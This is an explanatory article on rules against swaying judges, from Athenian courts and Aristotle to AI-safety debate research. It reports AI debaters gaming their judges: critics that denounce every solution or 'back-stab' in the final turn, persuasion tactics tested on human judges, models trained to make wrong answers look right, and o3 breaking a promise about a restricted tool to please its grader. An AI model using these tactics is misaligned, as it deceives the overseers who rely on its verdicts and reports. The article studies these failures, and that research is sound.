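# Rules against playing to the judge in debate, from classical courts and disputations to AI debate

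## Debate before a judge, and why winning can differ from being right

In a judged debate, two speakers argue about a question and a third party, the judge, decides who has won. The judge may be a person, a panel, a jury or an AI model. Law courts have worked this way since antiquity, and so have many religious and philosophical disputations. Since 2018, researchers have also proposed judged debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In all these settings, a speaker can win without being right. Courts and schools of debate have long had rules meant to prevent this, and AI researchers are now looking for rules of their own.

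Suppose a woman tells a judge that she lent her neighbour £500 and that he never paid it back. He says that he repaid her in cash. She produces a bank record of the loan, he has no receipt, and they argue about where each of them was on the day he says he paid. Now suppose that the neighbour instead talks about his sick mother, praises the judge's reputation for kindness and mentions that the woman owns three houses. None of this bears on whether he paid. If it wins him the case, he has won by playing to the judge, which means trying to win through features of the judge (emotions, biases, loyalties, limited attention) that are irrelevant to the question. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, compared moving a judge to anger, envy or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it.

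### Arguing to win and arguing to find out

Eristic, from the Greek *eris*, "quarrel", is arguing to win, by fair means or foul, rather than to find out what is true. The foul means include playing to the judge and tricking the opponent. *Dialectic And Eristic* (2014), a study of the term, traces the word to Plato's writings and cites the historian Theodor Gomperz's view that nobody ever applied it to himself.

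In Plato's *Phaedo* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates says that contentious people do not care about the truth of a matter and want only to make their views seem true to their hearers. He is about to die and is arguing that the soul survives death, and he admits that he may be contentious himself just now. To guard against this, he asks his friends to oppose him with every argument they can find. Hard opposition is therefore different from eristic, the contentious kind of argument he describes. Keating (2021), in *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, similarly argues that two people in Indian debate can fight over a claim and still seek the truth, provided that both accept rational norms for the fight.

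Plato's contrast turns on what a speaker wants, which a judge cannot see. Several traditions therefore wrote rules about conduct.

Athenian litigants pleaded before large juries of citizens. Aristotle reports that some courts, including the Areopagus in Athens, had a relevance rule that forbade speakers to stray from the matter being decided. Greek dialectic was a contest of question and answer in which one person defended a thesis and the other tried to refute it. In Plato's *Meno* (W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates says that friends should build on points the other person already grants, whereas an eristic, or contentious, questioner can be left to attempt a refutation. In *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle compared contentious reasoning to a foul in a race and catalogued arguments that appear to refute an opponent but do not.

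The Indian debate manuals sorted debates by their aim and the methods they allowed. In the Nyāya school of philosophy, as Keating explains, discussion (*vāda*) allows only rational methods. Disputation (*jalpa*) and wrangling (*vitaṇḍā*) also allow tricks, and a wrangler attacks the other side's claim without defending one of his own. The manuals also listed points of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*), which are faults that lose the debate for whoever commits them.

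Jewish tradition has rules for courts and a well-known saying about motives in disputes. The Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic teaching, contrasts disputes "for the sake of Heaven", such as those of the sages Hillel and Shammai, with the dispute of Korah, who led a revolt against Moses. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Pirkei Avot* says the Mishnah was the first Jewish book to record opposing views without assuming that one of them must be illegitimate. Muslim scholars wrote manuals on the conduct of judges (*adab al-qāḍī*) and on the etiquette of disputation (*ādāb al-baḥth*).

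### The 2018 proposal for AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a difficulty in training AI. People can teach a model by scoring its answers, but only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. Their proposal was to let a second model argue with the first in front of the person. In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
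2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One side's gain is the other side's loss, and each debater maximizes its probability of winning.

The debaters can be two copies of one model, trained by playing against each other. After training, users can skip the debate and take the answer from step 2.

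Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any of the earlier remarks might have chosen wrongly. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change the judge's mind. The judge has heard only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but if both debaters chose their best moves, that line is evidence about the rest. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching them play one game.

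The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a lying debater loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training should settle with both debaters telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Aristotle similarly thought that true things are practically always easier to prove and to believe, and he blamed the speakers when judges decided wrongly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether the premise holds outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

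A mathematical argument in favour of debate replaces the human judge with a program that can check only small facts. The question might be how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the program tests. With best play on both sides, such judges can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. A judge who checks one answer, with no opponent to attack it, can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. But in the proof, the judge program can be chosen to fit the problem, so the argument leaves out the errors that a speaker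 could play to.

The paper's one formal experiment had a fallible judge, an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. They could pick misleading pixels but could not misreport them. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels, and debate raised this to 88.9%. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. On random pixels the classifier's errors were more scattered. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, and the lying one had found the judge's weaknesses.

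Irving and colleagues had similar worries about human judges. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a debater might open with a popular falsehood that no reply could correct. They also conceded that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They answered partly that no debater has to lie, because each chooses what to argue for. They considered rewarding both sides whenever both were honest, but without a prior definition of honesty the debaters could collude on a consistent lie.

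### What training adds

AI debaters learn by reinforcement learning. A model makes an attempt and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that attempts like the well-rewarded ones become more likely. In AI debate the verdict supplies the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used an AI judge and sampled its verdict eight times for each debate. If six of the eight votes went to one debater, that debater received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

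In their debates, a proposer wrote a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic attacked it. The critic's reward rose as the proposer's fell, even when the solution was correct, so the critic lacked the freedom to agree, which Irving and colleagues had relied on. In Nyāya terms, the critic is closer to a wrangler than to a partner in discussion. In a plain-language post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. They accept that the critic may lie, because after training they keep only the proposer's first answer.

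If a judge's mistakes are random, training can do little to exploit them, since no style of argument benefits from them for long. Judge hacking occurs when a trained debater exploits its judge's systematic mistakes, such as a liking for long answers, and so wins more often without being right more often. This happened in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, where a critic with no word limit came to win almost every debate. How much a debater does this depends on the optimization pressure, that is, how hard training or selection pushes it towards whatever wins verdicts.

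Experimenters usually test whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also compares both with a judge who sees only the problem and the proposed answer. The early evidence was mixed. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates without full access to information did not make judges more accurate, but debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge.

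### A simple model of the verdict

A formula helps to show where the effort goes. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented:

log-odds of winning = a × (advantage in evidence) + b × (advantage in irrelevant features)

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, so log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The weights a and b measure how strongly the judge responds to each kind of advantage. For an ideal judge, b would be zero.

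In the loan case, suppose the lender is in the right and her better evidence adds 0.4 to her log-odds of winning. If neither side has any irrelevant advantage, her odds are about 1.5 to 1, and she wins about 60% of the time. Suppose the borrower then brings in his mother and the three houses, which lowers the lender's log-odds by 0.35. Her log-odds are now 0.05 and her chance of winning is about 51%, although the evidence has not changed.

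Suppose next that a debater has six hours to prepare. The first hour spent on evidence adds 0.20 to the log-odds of winning, and each further hour adds half as much as the one before (0.10, 0.05, 0.025), because the best documents turn up first. Each hour spent learning what the judge likes adds 0.08. A debater who cares only about winning spends two hours on evidence and four on the judge. With twenty hours, the debater spends eighteen on the judge. A debater on the wrong side, with less good evidence to find, would usually switch sooner. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since a training algorithm that reinforces whatever raised the reward will also drift toward what the judge likes.

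An opponent can help because the formula depends only on differences between the two sides. If both play to the judge equally well, their efforts cancel and the outcome depends on the evidence. They don't cancel when one role offers better opportunities to influence the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think their critic had such an advantage because it saw the solution before writing anything. The formula also separates evidence from efforts to play to the judge, which real speeches mix. For example, a long critique can both contain a sound objection and exhaust the judge.

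### Four ways a rule can act

A rule can bar the move. If the court forbids the borrower to mention his mother or the houses, he loses his 0.35 and the lender is back at 60%. The Areopagus had a relevance rule of this kind. Such a rule works only if someone can recognize the forbidden move.

A cap is less demanding. If the borrower may appeal to sympathy only briefly, so that the appeal is worth at most 0.1, the lender wins about 57% of the time. Kenton and colleagues limited their critic to at most 150 words. A word limit doesn't require anyone to sort relevant words from irrelevant ones, so it can remove both. They acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from properly explaining a real flaw.

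Rules can also equalize or hide whatever the move exploits. Irving and colleagues suggest holding two debates on a question, so that each debater speaks first once and any benefit of position evens out. Hiding the judge's identity changes how a debater prepares. An hour of studying judges in general might add 0.03, compared with 0.08 for an hour on the particular judge, so a third hour on evidence becomes worthwhile.

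The remaining way is to penalize the move without forbidding it. Suppose that each hour's worth of flattery brings an expected penalty of 0.06, which combines the size of the penalty with the chance of being caught. The net gain drops to 0.02, and the debater now spends four of the six hours on evidence. Irving and colleagues propose a penalty of this sort, suggesting that the judge be told to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater has exposed. Under the Indian points of defeat, the penalty is losing the whole debate.

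One rule can work in more than one of these ways. Kenton and colleagues set a word limit, but training enforced it partly by subtracting reward in proportion to the excess. A critic could therefore still gain by exceeding the limit if doing so won it enough extra votes to outweigh the penalty.

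## What AI debaters do to win over their judges

Evidence of AI debaters playing to the judge comes from training runs, in which models develop tactics on their own, and from controlled studies, in which researchers write a chosen tactic into a debate and measure how much it affects the verdict.

### A critic that learned to denounce

In one set of runs from 2026, researchers trained models to debate competition mathematics problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard test set. Both debaters started as copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model from Meta, in one series and Qwen3-30B itself in a second. Training did not change the judge.

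A proposer offered a solution, a critic critiqued it, and the judge decided whether to accept it. The two roles were the same as in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, and the critic again gained from a rejection even if the solution was correct. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic then responded, so the critic spoke last in both versions.

The researchers tracked two kinds of accuracy. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's solutions to unseen problems that are correct according to an answer key hidden from the judge. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that accept a correct solution or reject a wrong one. For comparison, they trained a consultant, which they expected to do worst, and a proposer rewarded directly from the answer key, which they expected to do best.

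With the weak judge, the proposers trained by debate ranked between those two, and their accuracy rose during training, but the judge's did not. In the longer version, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge had started to reject correct solutions.

The transcripts show that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof", whether or not it contained an error. In the longer version, the critic also learned to change sides. It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. In its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply, it declared the same solution "INCORRECT". The researchers called this a back-stab. Qwen3-30B, which had judged almost perfectly at the start of training, drifted the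 same way more slowly.

Proposer accuracy could still rise because training compares a proposer's attempts with one another. For each problem, the algorithm ran eight debates and reinforced the solutions that scored above the average of the eight. In an invented example, the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's harshness lowers these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so training still favours correct ones. The gap between the two rates has shrunk from 50 points to 20, though, and it would disappear if the critic could get every solution rejected.

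A laboratory that keeps only the proposer's answers, as Kenton and colleagues do, could tolerate such a critic, but the verdict would mislead anyone who used it to check whether a solution was correct.

The comparison with consultancy is weak evidence because the published curves come from a single random seed and the researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The tactics are less doubtful, since they appeared with both judges and anyone can read them in the transcripts. The researchers blamed the format, in which the critic gained nothing by being honest and always spoke last.

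### Tactics tested on human judges

A small AI model may be easier to sway than a person. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tried four tactics on human judges, using AI-written debates about detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a school's star quarterback disappears the day before an away game because his mother, who thinks football is dangerous, has locked him in the TV room. One debater accuses the mother, and the other says the boy staged his own disappearance.

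For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues had a language model write one plain debate between a side accusing the true culprit and a side accusing an innocent suspect. Each side gave three speeches, in which it described the case, argued for its accusation and then rebutted the other side. Debaters could interpret the facts but could not invent any. The judges had not read the story and relied on the six speeches. Liu and colleagues then produced versions in which one side used one of the four tactics. They made two variants for each combination of tactic and side, which gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates in total. The right and wrong sides used the tactics equally often, so the effect of a tactic can be separated from the effect of being right.

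Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by picking the real culprit. Across all four tactics combined, manipulation moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). In the formula for the verdict, that is about 0.35 in log-odds, the same amount the borrower gained by bringing up his mother and the three houses.

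| Tactic | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length, with one extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Rearranged information so that it framed what followed | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding terms that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy | Used straw men, false dilemmas and similar errors | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

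None of the four effects is statistically significant by itself, and the data give no sign that they differ from one another. The experiment therefore supports the claim that such tactics, taken together, work on people, but it can't show which one a rule should deal with first. The verbosity result is also hard to attribute to length alone, since the longer speeches contained an extra reason.

Liu and colleagues instructed the debaters to use each of these tactics rather than having them learn the tactics in training. They then tested the manipulated debates on six AI judges and kept a debate only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Unscreened attempts would probably have had a smaller effect. On the other hand, a debater in training gets far more attempts and keeps whatever works, so it might find more effective tactics.

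Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, which also put the opponents at a disadvantage. No opponent ever pointed out a straw man or complained about the jargon, so we can learn little from the experiment about how well doing so would have worked.

Few judges noticed the tactics unaided. When participants answered questions about bias after voting, 30% correctly identified the side that had used a tactic, and only 11% identified the type of tactic. Of those who identified the side, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. Because the questions came after the vote, some participants may have called a side biased after already rejecting it, so the gap doesn't establish that noticing a tactic protects a judge against it.

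Speaking order had a larger apparent effect than any tactic. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. They chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. However, the true culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the 63% and 41% come from different stories. Some of the gap may be due to how hard each case was to solve.

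Participants could explain their votes in writing, and 242 did. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about things like motive and opportunity.

### Evidence that persuasive debaters can help

A debater can become more persuasive by finding better evidence, so persuasiveness is not a fault in itself. If pressure to win improves the honest side's evidence more than either side's tricks, judges should decide more accurately when debaters are stronger.

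In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This method is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions.

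Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but in consultancy they became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. With the most persuasive models, AI judges of debates were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 54% and 78% in consultancy. This may be because, in a tournament between debaters, models won more often when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models.

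But these debates already had rules against playing to the judge. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched. Debaters had at most 150 words per argument, a limit Khan and colleagues introduced after finding that their AI judges preferred longer arguments, even worse ones. Those judges also favoured answers in a particular position, so Khan and colleagues had AI judges read each debate twice, with the answers swapped. When debaters could argue but not quote, judges were less accurate, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

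Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) studied training rather than selection in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. AI judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win, but training consultants to persuade did not improve accuracy. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

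These results concern whether the judge picks the right answer. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (July 2026) instead tests whether a proposer under pressure to win gives better answers. The debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions and the critic wrote 50 critiques of every solution. The judge gave each solution-critique pair a probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate which solution would win if the proposer chose the best of 2, 5 or 20, and could separately vary how many critiques the critic chose from.

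The 28 questions came from programming, formal proof and grid puzzles. Without a critic, harder selection on the programming questions overfitted to the judge, producing solutions that won more often but were correct less often. With a critic, harder selection raised accuracy. On the grid puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a round in which the proposer answered the critique helped on programming and puzzles but did harm on formal proofs.

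Making the critic more persuasive had almost no effect on accuracy. A critic that was only told to attack did about as well as one selected for winning. If this also held in training, researchers could get the benefit of opposition without training a critic that learns to denounce everything.

Arcadia Alignment is cautious about this result. Best-of-N selection can choose only among what the model already writes, whereas training can build up behaviour that was at first extremely rare. Selection also works on each question separately, so it cannot reward a habit that wins on every question, as the denouncing critic's did. The pressure on the proposer may also have been too weak for a stronger critic to matter.

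One of the published critiques shows that bad reasoning can sway a judge even when the verdict is right. The problem asked for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposed program used a wrong formula. One critic hedged, worked through small cases and reported that the formula kept matching. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. When another critic said that the right answer for a centre with two tips was 4, not the 6 given by the formula, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

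Arcadia Alignment gives this as an example of a critic that computed a counterexample. The right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one tip, and reaching the other then takes two attempts on average, each a step back to the centre and a step out. The formula does fail in this case, but the critic's arithmetic was also wrong, and the judge did not object.

### Wrong answers that look right

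When a model has no opponent, training it on a judge's approval can teach it to make its errors more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without access to the correct ones, then trained it on those verdicts. Zhou kept the model from reasoning at length before it answered, so that it would make many mistakes.

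After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%. The share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two figures follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (share wrong × rate of accepting wrong answers) − (share right × rate of rejecting right answers)

The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, which explains why the problem was smaller when Zhou let the model reason first. The model was then right about 84% of the time, so the gap could be at most about 16 points, and it was about 9.

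The accepted errors were shorter on average than before and no more elaborate. They were cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. They also fooled judges that had played no part in the training, so the model had learned something more general than how to exploit a quirk of its own judge. A judge from Meta's Llama family accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and one from Google's Gemma family accepted 92%, up from 76%.

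The same judge could detect these errors under a different procedure. When Zhou told it to recompute the problem and reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. This second procedure works only if the judge can solve the problem, as this one usually could.

Zhou notes that debate differs from training with a judge alone because an opponent can point out an error to the judge. Kenton and colleagues compared the two. With a judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate reduced this problem.

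### Aiming at the grader

A critic may denounce solutions only because it has been rewarded for doing so, without having any beliefs about the judge. But a model can also form beliefs about what its grader (the program or model that scores it) rewards, and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They give an example from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones, the model answered 4.

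Reward-seeking is hard to measure from ordinary behaviour, because a model aiming to please its grader acts the same as one aiming to do the task well whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of a model different beliefs by training them on different sets of invented articles and papers. In one set, graders rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The more the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the graders' supposed wishes, the more reward-seeking the model was.

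In one test, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A version from early in the training run broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

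*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by the same researchers, reports that the model's deference to the grader grew over the run, while its deference to users, developers or a fictional law changed comparatively little.

None of these models was a debater, and the checkpoints had not gone through safety training. But in AI debate the judge is the grader, so a reward-seeking debater could act on anything it believed about the judge's preferences and change tactics when it learned that the judge had changed. A rule banning one known tactic would work less well on such a debater than on one with a fixed bad habit.

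### The weaknesses that debaters exploit

The tactics in these experiments exploit several weaknesses in judges, and some exploit more than one. The back-stab, for example, combined an emotive tone with the advantage of speaking last.

| Weakness | What a debater can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion and tone | Condemn the other side harshly and repeatedly | Critics learned this in the competition mathematics runs |
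| Fallacy | Misstate the opponent's case or offer a false choice | Included in the pooled effect that Liu and colleagues found |
| Authority and jargon | Use expert-sounding terms or unsupported quotations | Jargon was part of the same pooled effect, and the AI judges of Khan and colleagues sometimes believed quotations that they had instructions not to trust |
| Length | Say more than the point needs | Debaters told to write more won more often before AI judges, as Khan and colleagues found |
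| Order | Frame the case early, or save the attack for the end | Critics learned the back-stab, and human judges tended to favour the first speaker |
| Prior belief | Argue for what the judge already thinks | Irving and colleagues raised the worry, but none of these experiments isolated it |

Liu and colleagues left prior belief out of the experiment on human judges because they found it difficult to manipulate through the text of a debate alone. But a debater that knew what its judge already believed could choose arguments to suit that belief.

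Zhou's wrong answers fit none of these rows. They contained ordinary mistakes in a form that judges associated with correct work. Rules about tone, jargon or length would not exclude them, because the model did nothing improper in presenting them.

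## Rules that keep speakers to the matter and bar appeals to emotion

A relevance rule makes sense only if irrelevant appeals move judges and somebody can tell which appeals are irrelevant. Athenian law rested on both assumptions. Experiments on human and AI judges support the first, with some surprising results, but the second is harder to establish.

### The rule in Athens

The Areopagus, a council of former magistrates that tried cases of intentional killing and wounding, forbade litigants to speak "outside the matter" (*exō tou pragmatos*). The popular courts, where juries of several hundred citizens heard most other cases, relied on oaths. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, the parties to a private suit swore to keep to the point. The jurors swore to listen to both sides equally and to vote on the charge itself, so a juror who acquitted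 a man out of pity for his children broke his own oath.

Speakers tested the limits even at the Areopagus. In *Against Simon*, which Lysias wrote for a man accused of wounding a rival, the defendant tells the court that Simon once beat up his commanding officer on campaign. The defendant then says he could add much more, but that the court does not allow talk outside the matter.

Historians disagree about how far speakers obeyed, partly because they disagree about what counted as relevant. Adriaan Lanni argues that the homicide courts had a much narrower idea of relevance than the popular courts, where litigants regularly spoke of their public services, their opponents' characters and the hardship a conviction would bring on their families. P. J. Rhodes argues that most speakers in the popular courts kept to the point, if "the point" includes the whole quarrel behind the charge.

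Aristophanes made fun of appeals to pity in his comedy *The Wasps*. An old man addicted to jury service holds a trial at home for a household dog accused of stealing cheese. His son brings in the dog's puppies to whine for mercy. The old man weeps but still means to convict, and he acquits the dog only because his son steers him to the wrong voting urn. In *Persuading Through Pity and Fear*, Lauritzen (2014) takes the scene as a sign that defendants commonly brought their children into court and that Athenians may have thought this improper.

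In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates says at his trial that he has three sons, one nearly grown and two still small, but that he will not bring them before the court to win mercy. He argues that a judge must decide what is just and has sworn to follow the laws, so a defendant who begs for mercy is asking him to break his oath. In refusing, Socrates still lets the jurors know about his children. Lauritzen points out that he used some strong emotional appeals in the speech while rejecting others.

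### Aristotle's argument for the rule

Aristotle begins the *Rhetoric* by complaining that earlier handbooks taught speakers to arouse prejudice, pity and anger but neglected the enthymeme, a short argument from premises that listeners already accept. He considered the enthymeme the substance of persuasion. He says the handbook writers would have nothing left to say if every city enforced a rule like that of the Areopagus.

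He defends the rule by dividing the work of a trial. The litigant only has to show that something did or did not happen. The law should settle in advance whether such an act is serious or unjust, and where the law doesn't cover the question, the judge must decide it without taking instructions from the litigants. An angry juror will misjudge good evidence as well as bad, just as the warped carpenter's rule in his comparison gives wrong measurements of everything.

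Aristotle wanted the law to leave judges as little as possible to decide. He argued that a few sensible lawmakers are easier to find than many sensible judges, and that lawmakers have time to think, whereas courts decide at short notice. His weightiest reason was that lawmakers decide about future cases in general, while jurors judge particular people, and friendship, hatred or self-interest can cloud the jurors' view.

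He also explains why courts need the rule more than political assemblies do. A citizen voting in the assembly is deciding about his own interests, so he has good reason to resist distraction. A juror is deciding about other people's affairs, so he may listen for his own satisfaction and surrender to the speakers instead of judging between them. By this reasoning, the people who judge AI debates in experiments need as much protection as jurors, because the answer affects them only through a small bonus.

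### Emotion that belongs to the case

Yet Aristotle goes on to teach the appeals to emotion he has just condemned. In the next chapter he lists three means of persuasion: the speaker's character, the listeners' frame of mind and the argument itself. Book II then explains how to produce the right frame of mind, one emotion at a time. He observes that a judge who is friendly to the accused thinks he has done little or no wrong, while an angry judge thinks the opposite.

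Jonathan Barnes thinks Aristotle simply contradicted himself. Other scholars suggest that an editor joined texts from different periods of Aristotle's life, or that Aristotle described an ideal rhetoric first and a practical one afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* cites his remark in Book III that some methods are not right but are necessary because of the audience's deficiencies. On this view, speakers can rely less on argument alone when their audience is worse.

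Lauritzen argues that there is no contradiction, because the ban in Book I covers only emotion that is foreign to the case. The handbooks taught ways of moving jurors that had no connection with any argument, while the methods in Book II can be part of one. For example, Aristotle defines anger as a painful desire to avenge a conspicuous slight, so a speaker who uses this definition to anger jurors has to convince them that somebody committed such a slight.

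In the loan case, suppose the lender proves that her neighbour forged a receipt. The judge may well become angry, but the anger comes from evidence about whether the neighbour repaid her, which he can dispute. If he appeals to his mother's illness, the lender could prove that his mother was healthy and still be no closer to showing that he owes the money.

This reading makes good sense of the *Rhetoric*, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Anyone can see when a litigant brings his children into court, but deciding whether a burst of indignation belongs to an argument requires following the argument.

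Quintilian, the Roman teacher of rhetoric, went further and defended appeals that the rule would bar. He argued that speakers need them when truth and justice cannot prevail by any other means. In the formula for the verdict, this gives the honest side an irrelevant advantage to offset the judge's failure to respond to evidence. But the dishonest side can make the same appeals, and a judge who could tell which speaker deserved to use them would hardly need to hear them.

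A better defence is that emotion can show a judge what matters. US Supreme Court justice William Brennan credited *Goldberg v. Kelly*, one of his best-known opinions, to his empathy for people who might wrongly lose their welfare benefits (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, *Heart Versus Head*, 2015). A judge who cannot imagine losing their only income may underestimate the harm of cutting it off by mistake. Lauritzen similarly takes from Aristotle the view that a conclusion reached by argument alone can be inferior, even in principle, to one also informed by emotion. Maroney adds in *Why Choose?* (2015) that demanding dispassion makes judges' work harder and encourages them to suppress their feelings, which she considers a poor way to manage them.

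American courts have sometimes accepted appeals to emotion. In 1897, one declared that "Tears have always been considered legitimate arguments before a jury". Judges tend to hold themselves to a stricter standard. Elena Kagan replied that "it's law all the way down" when asked at her confirmation hearing whether a judge should ever rely on feelings.

### Sympathy in real judges

Wistrich and colleagues tested whether judges meet this standard. Between 2008 and 2013, they gave short written cases to more than 1,800 judges, most of them American, at professional training events. Each judge read one version of a case and ruled on it anonymously. The versions posed the same legal question but differed in how likeable the litigant was.

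The table gives three of the experiments. Its last column converts the difference into log-odds, for comparison with the borrower's gain of 0.35 in the loan case.

| Legal question | More sympathetic litigant | Less sympathetic litigant | Judges ruling for each | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport "forging an identification card"? | A father trying to pay for his daughter's liver transplant | A man hired to find someone who stole from a drug cartel | 56% and 40% | 0.7 |
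| Can a doctor's statement obtained after an arrest support a medical-marijuana defence? | A 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer | An unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures and a criminal record | 84% and 54% | 1.5 |
| May a jail strip-search everyone who enters its general population? | A student arrested at a protest | A violent robber | 84% and 50% | 1.6 |

All three differences are large compared with the invented 0.35, although the forgery result also means that most judges would have ruled the same way for either man. More experienced judges in that experiment were no less susceptible. The federal judges among them also had to choose a sentence, and a defendant's motives are a proper consideration in sentencing. They could have limited their sympathy to that decision, but it also affected how they read the statute.

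For the strip-search case, Wistrich and colleagues wrote a second pair of versions in which the plaintiff sued on behalf of everyone the policy affected. The student's success rate fell from 84% to 65%, while the robber's stayed at about half. The researchers think the class action made judges picture the other prisoners, most of whom would resemble the robber more than the student. This resembles Aristotle's point that lawmakers consider cases in general, while jurors see a particular person. Asking judges to decide for everyone in the same position might therefore reduce the effect of sympathy without restricting what speakers say. The evidence is thin, because the test of whether the class action changed the effect of sympathy was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). In an earlier test of the strip-search case with appellate judges in Ohio, a nun arrested at an antiwar protest even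 did worse than an armed robber, though the difference could easily have been chance.

Maroney accepts that litigants' characteristics influenced the rulings but doubts that the experiments show much about emotion in general. She thinks quick rulings on paper measure the affect heuristic, a rapid feeling of liking or disliking that replaces a harder judgment. Judges in real cases deal with people over time and feel a wider range of emotions.

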